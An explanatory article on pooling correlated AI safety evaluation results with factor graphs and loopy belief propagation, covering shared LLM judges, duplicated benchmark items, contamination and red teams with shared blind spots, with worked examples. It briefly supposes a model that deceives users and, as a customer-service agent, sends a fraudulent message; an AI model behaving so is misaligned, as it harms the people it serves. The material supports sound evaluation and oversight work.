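# Loopy belief propagation for pooling correlated AI safety evaluations

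## What are factor graphs and belief propagation, and how would they pool safety evaluations?

Belief propagation is an algorithm for calculating probabilities in a model with many linked unknowns. It runs on a factor graph, a diagram that shows which quantities are directly related, and passes short lists of numbers, called messages, along the diagram's lines until every unknown has a probability. These probabilities are exact if the diagram has no loops. People often run the same procedure repeatedly on diagrams with loops, which gives an approximation that can be very good or quite bad. This is called loopy belief propagation, and its best-known successes are in decoding signals from noisy channels. It is attractive for AI safety because evaluation results tend to overlap, and a factor graph can represent the overlap. No published study seems to have run loopy belief propagation on pooled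 safety evaluations, so the evidence on how well it would work there comes mostly from diagnosis, test scoring, crowdsourcing and combining AI judges.

Pooling matters because a decision about a model seldom rests on one clean test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one question was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, a threshold the company labels CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On a test of evading screening by DNA-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the mark for even "low concern". Red teams, people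 who try to draw dangerous help out of a model, also tested it. The biologists gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and applied the matching safeguards. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but "may" is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, and the discussion of this threshold gives no pooled probability. Readers can't tell how much each result affected the conclusion, or whether results with something in common were counted once or several times. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was involved in all three kinds of automated test. A decision-maker would like a single probability that the hazard is real, given all the evidence. The hazard variable, H, is the unobserved fact in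 question, here a dangerous capability or flaw.

Some groups already try to produce numbers of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that current practice compares capability scores with thresholds in isolation and ignores how capabilities interact. They instead propose nine risk models for cyberattacks, built as Bayesian networks, which are probability models drawn as arrows between variables. The networks take scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as evidence, using experts' estimates of what a given score implies for, say, the chance that an attack succeeds. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), calls such networks the "aggregation backbone" and allows exact or approximate computation on them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber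 Threats* (2026) points out another advantage, that they need no history of catastrophic failures. Someone's judgement has to replace that history, though, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Their networks also estimate expected damage from random samples, and nobody has really tried the narrower job of pooling several tests of one flaw by message passing.

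### Bayes' rule and the independence assumption

The starting point is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hazard is real before the result comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds updated on that result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hazard is real, divided by its probability if it isn't. If a test flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises prior odds of 0.25 to posterior odds of 2, a probability of about 0.67.

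A second result has its own ratio, and we can multiply the two ratios if the results are conditionally independent given the hazard. This means that once we know whether the model is hazardous, the first result doesn't help us predict the second. Naive pooling multiplies the ratios for all the results as if this condition held, so when two flags come from the same mistake, it counts the same evidence twice. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) makes this point about panels of LLM judges, which are large language models that grade other models' answers. These judges share training data, prompts and failure modes, so methods that assume independence "can over-count agreement".

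### The factor graph

A factor graph specifies what the results have in common. *Understanding and Improving Belief Propagation* (Mooij, 2008) defines it using the joint probability, which is the probability of one complete assignment of values to all the variables. In most models of interest, this probability is a product of factors, each a non-negative function of only a few variables, multiplied by a constant that makes the probabilities of all assignments sum to 1. The graph has a circle for each variable and a rectangle for each factor. A line, or edge, joins a factor to a variable exactly when the factor depends on that variable.

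Take a small case with invented numbers. H is the claim that a model has some dangerous flaw. J is the claim that the judge, an LLM which grades the model's answers, over-flags, so that it often marks harmless answers as dangerous. Each has a prior probability of 0.2. A benchmark that this judge grades either flags the model or doesn't, with these probabilities:

| Hazard real (H) | Judge over-flags (J) | Probability of a flag |
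|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 0.8 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

The three factors are the prior on H, the prior on J, and the table above (the flag factor), which depends on both H and J. The graph is a straight line that runs from the prior on H to H, then to the flag factor, then to J and its prior. It has no closed path, so it is a tree.

The graph includes J because the same judge may grade other benchmarks too. J would then be a shared cause, an unobserved variable other than the hazard that affects several results. *CARE* (2026) applies this idea to aggregating LLM judges by explicitly modeling any biases they share as hidden variables.

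Mooij points out that Bayesian networks like those in the cyber-risk work are a special case of factor graphs, with each conditional probability table becoming one factor. He also describes the model's modularity in a medical setting, and the same advantage applies here. If an evaluator audits the judge and learns that it over-flags less often than people feared, only one factor has to change, and the rules of probability determine how that change affects every other variable.

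### Two rules for passing messages

An evaluator wants the marginal of H, which is its exact probability given all the evidence, with every other unknown averaged out. The direct method is to list every combination of the unknowns, multiply the factors for each, and add up the results for the combinations in which the hazard is real. Two yes-or-no unknowns make four combinations, and the count doubles with each further unknown. In Mooij's table, 20 unknowns give about a million combinations, 50 give about 10^15, and 200 give more than 10^60. Exact inference, meaning any method that computes marginals without approximation, can often take less computation than a full listing by merging variables until no closed path remains. The amount of computation then depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree.

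Belief propagation replaces the one huge sum with many small ones. A message is a function that is sent along one edge and summarises what one side of the graph implies about the variable on that edge. For a yes-or-no variable, it is a pair of numbers. Under the first rule, the message from a variable v to a factor f is the product of the messages v has received from its other factors.

$$m_{v \to f}(v) \;\propto\; \prod_{g \in N(v),\; g \neq f} m_{g \to v}(v)$$

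The second rule is for messages from a factor f to a variable v. The algorithm multiplies f by the messages from its other variables, then sums over those variables' values.

$$m_{f \to v}(v) \;\propto\; \sum_{\mathbf{u}} f(v, \mathbf{u}) \prod_{u \in \mathbf{u}} m_{u \to f}(u)$$

Here N(v) is the set of factors attached to v, **u** stands for the other variables attached to f, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant". The belief at a variable is the algorithm's estimate of its marginal, computed by multiplying all the incoming messages and rescaling the result to sum to 1.

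Now let the benchmark flag the model. Each message is a pair, with the number for "no" first and the number for "yes" second.

1. The prior on J sends J the pair (0.8, 0.2). J has only one other factor, the flag factor, so it passes (0.8, 0.2) on unchanged.
2. The flag factor computes its message to H by averaging the table over J. If the hazard is real, the probability of a flag is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. If it isn't, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. The message is (0.24, 0.82).
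3. H multiplies this by its own prior, (0.8, 0.2), and gets (0.192, 0.164). Rescaled, the belief that the hazard is real is 0.164/0.356 = 0.461.

In odds, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.24 = 3.417. The prior odds of 0.25 become 0.854, which is again a probability of 0.461. The full list of combinations confirms it:

| H | J | Prior | Probability of a flag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
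| no | no | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.064 |
| yes | no | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| no | yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| yes | yes | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 |

The products add up to 0.356. The two rows with a real hazard contribute 0.164 of that, and the ratio is 0.461.

The flag factor's message has a ratio of 3.417 because it blends two cases, a sound judge and an over-flagging one, according to how likely each is. A flag from a judge known to be sound would have a ratio of 8 and would raise the probability of a hazard to 0.667. A flag from a known over-flagger would be nearly worthless, with a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and would raise the probability only to 0.220. By symmetry, the flag also raises the probability that the judge over-flags to 0.461, which seems right because a flag is some evidence of a hazard and some evidence of an over-flagging judge. H and J were independent before the flag but are now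 dependent, so learning that the judge over-flags would cut the probability of a hazard from 0.461 to 0.220. A factor's coupling is how strongly it ties two variables together in this way, and it greatly affects how badly belief propagation can fail on other graphs.

### Why a message leaves out what came from its recipient

Both rules leave out the incoming message from the node that will receive the new message. *A visual introduction to Gaussian Belief Propagation* (Ortiz, Evans and Davison, 2021) describes a variable's message to a factor as what the belief about the variable would be "if the receiving factor node did not exist".

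Without the exclusion, the calculation would count the same flag twice. After the flag, the belief in H is 0.461. Suppose H sent that figure back to the flag factor instead of the bare prior of 0.2 that the rule calls for. The flag factor would then use the higher hazard probability to compute its message to J, giving a ratio of about 2.00 instead of 3.417. The probability of an over-flagging judge would come out at 0.334 instead of the correct 0.461. The flag would first raise the probability of the hazard, and that higher probability would then make an over-flagging judge seem less likely than it should be.

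On a tree, this exclusion is enough to prevent double-counting. Cutting any edge splits a tree into two separate pieces, and a message across that edge summarises all the evidence in the piece it comes from and none from the piece it enters. The messages that meet at a variable therefore come from pieces with no evidence in common. Those pieces are independent of one another once the variable's value is fixed, so Bayes' rule allows their messages to be multiplied. The algebra only involves taking common terms outside sums. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, report that on a tree every variable reaches its correct probability, and further rounds change nothing, after at most as many rounds as there are edges in the longest path.

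A second piece of evidence about the hazard can also change the estimate of the judge's reliability, which simply multiplying likelihood ratios would not do. Suppose a human red team, which makes no use of the judge, also finds the flaw, and that red teams report a flaw with probability 0.6 when it is there and 0.1 when it isn't (they sometimes mistake harmless behaviour for a flaw). This adds one factor, attached to H alone, so the graph is still a tree. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds on the hazard become 0.25 × 3.417 × 6 = 5.125, a probability of 0.837. The red team's finding also passes through H to the flag factor and from there to J. The message from H to the flag factor now puts the probability of the hazard at 0.6, since it includes the red team's result and leaves out the flag. The probability that the judge over-flags drops from 0.461 to 0.293, because the red team's result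 makes it more likely that the judge was flagging a real hazard. Enumerating the four combinations of H and J gives the same two probabilities.

At least one recent system applies the exclusion to language models. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) treats each of several LLMs as a variable in a factor graph, lets them exchange messages when their answers disagree, and drops a model's own earlier message from its update to prevent "self-reinforcing echo effects". This would be enough on a tree. By default, however, the system connects every model to every active consistency check, which creates many loops. A model's message can still return to it through other models, because the exclusion only blocks direct returns.

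### Graphs with cycles

A cycle is a path through the graph that returns to its start without using an edge twice. In *Loopiness*, a section of an online textbook on machine learning, Winn explains that each message on a cycle depends on another message on the same cycle, so none of them can be computed first. Loopy belief propagation therefore starts with a placeholder message, which usually treats all values as equally likely, and then recomputes the messages repeatedly. The messages may settle at a fixed point, where another round of updates leaves them unchanged. If they oscillate instead, damping, which mixes each newly computed message with the old one, may help.

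Researchers have long questioned whether the values the algorithm settles on can be trusted. Judea Pearl introduced the algorithm to artificial intelligence in its usual form in 1988, although Mooij notes that Robert Gallager had already proposed it for error-correcting codes in 1963 and that a close relative in physics dates from the 1930s. Pearl proved it correct for graphs without loops and warned that otherwise "messages may circulate indefinitely around the loops" or settle on values that are not the true probabilities. In 1993, communications engineers introduced turbo codes, which came close to the theoretical limit on sending data through a noisy channel. Five years later, McEliece and colleagues showed that the decoder for these codes was Pearl's algorithm running on a graph with loops, but they could not explain why it worked there without a theorem to guarantee it. Murphy, Weiss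 and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, a 1999 conference paper that went online later, asked whether codes were a special case. They found that the algorithm gave good approximations on three kinds of network but oscillated on a large medical one.

### Two ways for a pooled number to be wrong

A pooled estimate can be wrong because the graph omits a dependence, such as a judge shared by two benchmarks that the evaluator drew as unrelated. It can also be wrong when the graph is correct but the inference on it is only approximate. These problems need separate fixes, since exact inference on a wrong graph still gives a wrong answer, and correcting the graph does not make a bad approximation accurate.

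Winn thinks that errors in the model are usually larger than errors from approximate inference, so a better model gains more accuracy than approximate inference loses. His example resembles an AI evaluation. A job candidate answers four test questions that draw on two skills, and two of the questions need both skills, which creates a cycle in the graph. Loopy belief propagation estimates the probabilities that the candidate has each skill as 0.809 and 0.010, while the exact figures are 0.800 and 0.024. Winn accepts errors of a percentage point or two, which is reasonable for hiring but less reassuring for a rare hazard. If 0.024 were the chance that a model can help to build a weapon, an estimate of 0.010 would understate that chance by more than half.

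It is also hard to avoid both errors at once. With a single flag, an evaluator could delete J from the graph and keep the averaged ratio of 3.417, and the answer for the hazard would still be 0.461. The deletion causes an error when the same judge grades a second benchmark, because the two flags then have a common cause that is missing from the graph. Putting J back fixes this but creates a cycle from H through the first benchmark to J and back through the second, so belief propagation is no longer exact.

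## Why are safety evaluation results correlated, and what does ignoring that cost?

A shared judge is only one reason several safety results can be wrong together. Evaluators also copy each other's test items and attacks, and the models they test may have seen the questions in training. Researchers have measured several of these overlaps since 2025, and some are so large that nine verdicts provide about as much information as two independent ones.

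Two good tests of the same flaw should agree, because models with the flaw fail both and models without it pass both. Naive pooling handles this agreement correctly, but it goes wrong when the tests' errors are also correlated. Most benchmark studies correlate scores across many models without data on which models are actually hazardous, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the tests share errors or both work.

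### Copied test items and leaked answers

The simplest form of overlap is a repeated question. *Intent Laundering* (2026) looked for near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another one. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no close match, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, but the share at the looser threshold was 16%, still over four times the figure for the maths problems. A model that refuses a request will almost certainly refuse a near-copy of it, so 500 requests with many near-copies are much weaker evidence than 500 distinct ones.

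Developers also reuse items from one test in another. Two practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had each sampled requests from AdvBench, one to build a new attack dataset and the other to develop a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some participants found labelling errors in datasets they reused. Pooling results from several projects like these would count any shared requests, and any errors in them, more than once.

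Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, can raise many scores at once. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% across the six benchmarks, 10.8 points more than the clean version. Deleting exact copies from the training data may not be enough to prevent this, since *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that training on data similar to the test questions also inflates scores. It also cites a finding that the inflation is about 2.5 times larger in models with 8 billion parameters than in models with 1 billion.

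The six benchmarks tested maths and science. In safety testing, the direction of the error would depend on the test. Leaked virology questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is, and leaked harmful requests paired with refusals would make it look safer.

Checking only how well benchmarks correlate can also miss a leak. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated a leak by raising one benchmark's scores for a random subset of models, which made that benchmark harder to predict from the others. A single benchmark corrupted by a leak can therefore look like an unusually independent source of evidence.

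### One judge for several benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks use an LLM judge, and often the same one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks, three of which use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the official version of AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks and also has GPT-4o-mini as its judge. An evaluator who pooled the results of these four benchmarks would be relying on the same judge for all of them.

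Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 open models to each benchmark's prompts, then graded the same answers with all five scorers. A scorer is a judge model together with its instructions and rating scale. Changing the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive.

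Some scorers differed widely, though. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12% of the same kind of answers unsafe. The three scorers that use GPT-4o-mini gave roughly 29%, 35% and 45%. Sharing a judge might explain why those three fall close together in the middle, but their instructions differ, and with only five scorers it could easily be chance.

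The over-flagging judge in the running example is a realistic worry. The AI Safety Research Group at the University of Stuttgart tested ten models as judges of question-and-answer pairs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). Switching the judge model changed leniency, or how readily the judge accepts an answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that the judge can also change which model wins. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, three different models came first, depending on which of five judges graded them.

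There is also some evidence that LLM judging makes benchmarks resemble one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. In one analysis, grading by an LLM strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank the models similarly, with a regression coefficient of 0.526, while measuring the same concept had a coefficient of −0.058. However, the LLM-judged benchmarks in this comparison all measured refusal, so it is hard to separate the effect of the judging from the effect of the subject.

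Desai and colleagues also replaced the default judge on four benchmarks with a different model, and their conclusions hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because they compared rankings. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change the ranking, but its harshness can push a model's score past a danger threshold. A shared judge could therefore preserve every ranking and still produce false alarms about the same model on all four benchmarks.

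### Different judges, same mistakes

Using several judges from different companies helps less than it should, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

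Two people who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. That explains less well why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the 349-model leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

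Shared mistakes distort grading because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Raw agreement is a poor guide to similarity, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

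$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap.

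Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models to questions with known answers, without showing the judges the answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

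They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of models from different developers become more similar as the models become more accurate. Replacing a panel's judges with better ones may therefore make the panel less diverse. The models were tested on knowledge and problem-solving, so the overlap in judgements about harm could be smaller or larger. The overlap should be greatest when the judges are all one model with different prompts. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) designed an aggregation method for this case.

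### General capability and general caution

Safety scores can also move together because some models are more capable than others. How much capability affects a score depends a lot on how the test is scored. R-Judge tests whether models can tell if records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that its headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the rate at which models recognised harmless records as harmless correlated at 0.16. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, although the average difference was only 0.04.

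Whether general capability is a shared cause depends on the hazard. Capability is a large part of the hazard when evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so those tests should track it. When they test whether a model deceives its users, capability is a shared cause, and five tests on which more capable models score better could all be misleading in the same way.

No single factor, including capability, explains all the variation in models' safety scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few hidden variables that could explain the scores. One variable explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context.

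Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. This suggests that general caution raises the refusal scores and lowers the other one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will comply with harmful requests can treat the 0.89 correlation as agreement between two good tests. If the evaluator is asking something broader, such as whether the model's values are sound, the two refusal scores are probably closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

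Scores on other safety benchmarks are only weakly correlated. Wang and colleagues compared three benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmark scores. They also found that estimating these correlations from a few models can be misleading. With seven models, the correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

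### Red teams with the same attacks

The evidence on red teams is thinner. Attacks and target requests pass from team to team, as when practitioners built on AdvBench, and according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, people who reuse a dataset often accept its apparent diversity without checking it. Automated red teams may have a related problem, because repeated training can narrow the range of what a model produces. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore tracks the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

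Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to three standard jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. But the interval around this figure runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their results may agree because both tests work. An evaluator would instead need to know how likely one team is to miss a real flaw when another team has already missed it. Measuring that would require several teams to attack models with known flaws, ideally planted ones.

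### How many independent results is that?

For judges, researchers have managed to measure correlated errors directly, and a standard formula turns the correlation into an effective number of results. Suppose that n results have equally noisy errors and that the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. If the errors were independent, averaging the results would divide the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, since each error overlaps with n − 1 others. The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average:

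$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten results with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent results. Collecting more hardly helps, because the effective number of independent results can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine LLM judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Items that are hard for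 everyone explained only 6.8% of this gap.

Unanimous verdicts, which tend to convince people that a question is settled, were the most misleading. If the nine judges had made errors independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about one time in 10,000, but they were wrong about one time in 11. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

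The size of the gap varies with the task. Kohli repeated the test on two other datasets and found shortfalls of 14.0 and 7.6 points, with effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can be useful, but the low number does mean that judges 6 to 21 added very little. None of these tasks is a safety evaluation, but the panels have the same structure as those safety evaluators use.

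### Repeated flags from one judge

The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, but an evaluator who wants the probability of a hazard needs Bayes' rule. The running example shows how inaccurate naive pooling can be. As before, the hazard H and the over-flagging judge J each have a prior probability of 0.2. Suppose the same judge grades several benchmarks and flags the model on all of them. The flags are independent given H and J.

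For two flags, the exact calculation weighs both possibilities for the judge:

- Hazard real: 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.9²) = 0.1348
- Hazard not real: 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.1088

The probability of a hazard is therefore 0.1348/0.2436 = 0.553. Naive pooling multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by 3.417 twice, which gives odds of 2.918 and a probability of 0.745. The gap widens quickly:

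| Flags from the same judge | Naive pooling | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.971 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.592 |

After five flags, naive pooling gives a probability of hazard close to 1, while the exact probability is about 0.59. A sound judge would almost never flag a harmless model five times, so either the model is hazardous, the judge over-flags, or both. The flags barely help to distinguish a hazardous model with a sound judge from a harmless model with an over-flagging judge, because both combinations produce a flag 80% of the time. Each of those two explanations has a probability of about 0.41, and the remaining 0.18 is the probability that the model is hazardous and the judge over-flags.

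More flags from this judge still raise the probability, but very slowly, because flags are only slightly more common when both problems are present. It would take 24 of them to raise it above 0.837, the earlier result from one flag plus one finding from a human red team.

An evaluator might try to correct naive pooling by replacing the five flags with the equivalent number of independent flags. When the model is harmless, two flags from this judge have a correlation of 0.43, so five flags count as about 1.84. Raising each flag's likelihood ratio, 3.417, to the power of 1.84 instead of 5 gives a probability of 0.705. This is much better than the naive 0.991 but still well above the correct 0.592. A single correlation isn't enough because the dependence in this example is almost entirely between false flags, and the correlation is only 0.01 when the hazard is real.

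Naive pooling can also understate the hazard. If the judge flags one benchmark and passes the other, naive pooling gives 0.168, while the exact answer is 0.260. The pass is evidence that the judge doesn't flag everything, which makes its one flag more believable.

Naive pooling can also get the verdict wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example with three judges in which an evaluator knows each judge's exact accuracy, assumes independence, and becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer. The paper also proves that adding judges need not fix this. In its model, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes most of them choose the same wrong answer. Naive pooling treats their agreement as decisive, so it keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added. The model is artificial, but the 51 items on which all nine of Kohli's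 judges failed look worryingly similar.

### Clean results and a shared blind spot

Naive pooling can cause false reassurance as well as false alarms, and false reassurance is probably worse. Suppose the prior probability of a hazard is again 0.2 and red teams never report a flaw that isn't there. The teams have learned from the same attack collections, so with probability 0.3 they all share a blind spot that hides this hazard. Otherwise, each team finds the hazard, if it exists, with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Five teams look, and none finds anything.

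A single team misses a real hazard with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Naive pooling treats the five teams' misses as independent, so it puts the chance that all five miss a real hazard at 0.65⁵ = 0.116. This lowers the odds of a hazard from 0.25 to 0.029, a probability of 2.8%. But the blind spot affects either all five teams or none, so the chance that all five miss is actually 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ = 0.322. The odds are then 0.080, a probability of 7.4%.

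| Teams that find nothing | Naive pooling | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7.0% |

More clean results from such teams cannot lower the probability of the hazard below 7.0%. If the hazard is real and five teams have missed it, there is a 93% chance that the blind spot is the reason, in which case a sixth team with the same blind spot will miss it too. Naive pooling has no such floor, and with ten teams it underestimates the risk by a factor of about twenty.

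When the hazard is real, the correlation between two teams' misses is only 0.23, which would not have alarmed anyone. With that correlation, the effective number of independent teams can't exceed about 4.3, and clean results from 4.3 independent teams would leave a risk of 3.7%, roughly half the true floor.

A team with a different method would add far more evidence than another team of the same kind. If a sixth team also misses real hazards 65% of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the other five, and it too finds nothing, the probability of a hazard drops from 7.4% to 5.0%. That is lower than a thousand more teams of the original kind could bring it.

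## How are benchmarks and red-team findings written as a factor graph, and where do cycles come from?

Suppose an evaluator worries that a model complies with harmful requests (H₁) and that it deceives its users (H₂). Benchmarks 1 and 2 test H₁, and benchmarks 3 and 4 test H₂. One LLM judge grades the first three benchmarks and another grades the fourth.

There are also three red-team reports. A human team and a team with an automated attack tool both report that the model answers harmful requests written in a simple cipher. A third team, using the same tool, reports that the model sent a fraudulent message while working as a customer-service agent. The model could have done this because it obeys harmful requests or because it tends to deceive.

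The simplest graph has only the two hazards as variables. Each hazard has a factor for its prior, and each of the seven results has a factor joined to the hazard it bears on. The evaluator already knows the results, so they enter the factors as fixed values rather than as variables. The factor for the fraudulent message joins both hazards, so the graph is connected, with 11 nodes and 10 edges. A connected graph with one fewer edge than nodes is a tree, so belief propagation is exact on it.

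The graph wrongly treats benchmarks 1 and 2 as independent given H₁, although the same judge graded both, and it counts the cipher weakness twice. Exact inference on this tree is equivalent to naive pooling.

### Factors for benchmark results

Benchmarks 1 and 2 each end in a single verdict, flag or no flag, so an error table is enough for each. It lists the probability of the verdict for each combination of H₁ and J₁, the claim that the first judge over-flags. The running example's flag probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9) form one such table. If the judge passes the model instead, each entry p becomes 1 − p.

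Benchmark 3 reports a count: the judge marked k of n answers as deceptive. If the answers are independent given H₂ and J₁, the factor is binomial:

$$f_{B_3}(h,j) = \binom{n}{k}\, p_{hj}^{\,k}\,(1-p_{hj})^{n-k}, \qquad p_{hj} = e_h s_j + (1-e_h)(1-t_j)$$

Here $e_h$ is the true share of deceptive answers, which depends on whether the hazard is real. The judge's sensitivity $s_j$ is the share of deceptive answers it catches, and its specificity $t_j$ is the share of honest answers it passes.

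The same score can be strong evidence for or against a hazard, depending on the judge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of answers are deceptive if the hazard is real and 2% if it isn't. A sound judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while an over-flagging one has 0.95 and 0.90. The judge flags 11 answers out of 100. If the judge is sound, the likelihood ratio is about 127 in favour of the hazard. If it over-flags, the ratio is about 0.12, or about eight to one against the hazard, because such a judge would flag about 12 answers if the hazard were absent and 18 or 19 if it were real.

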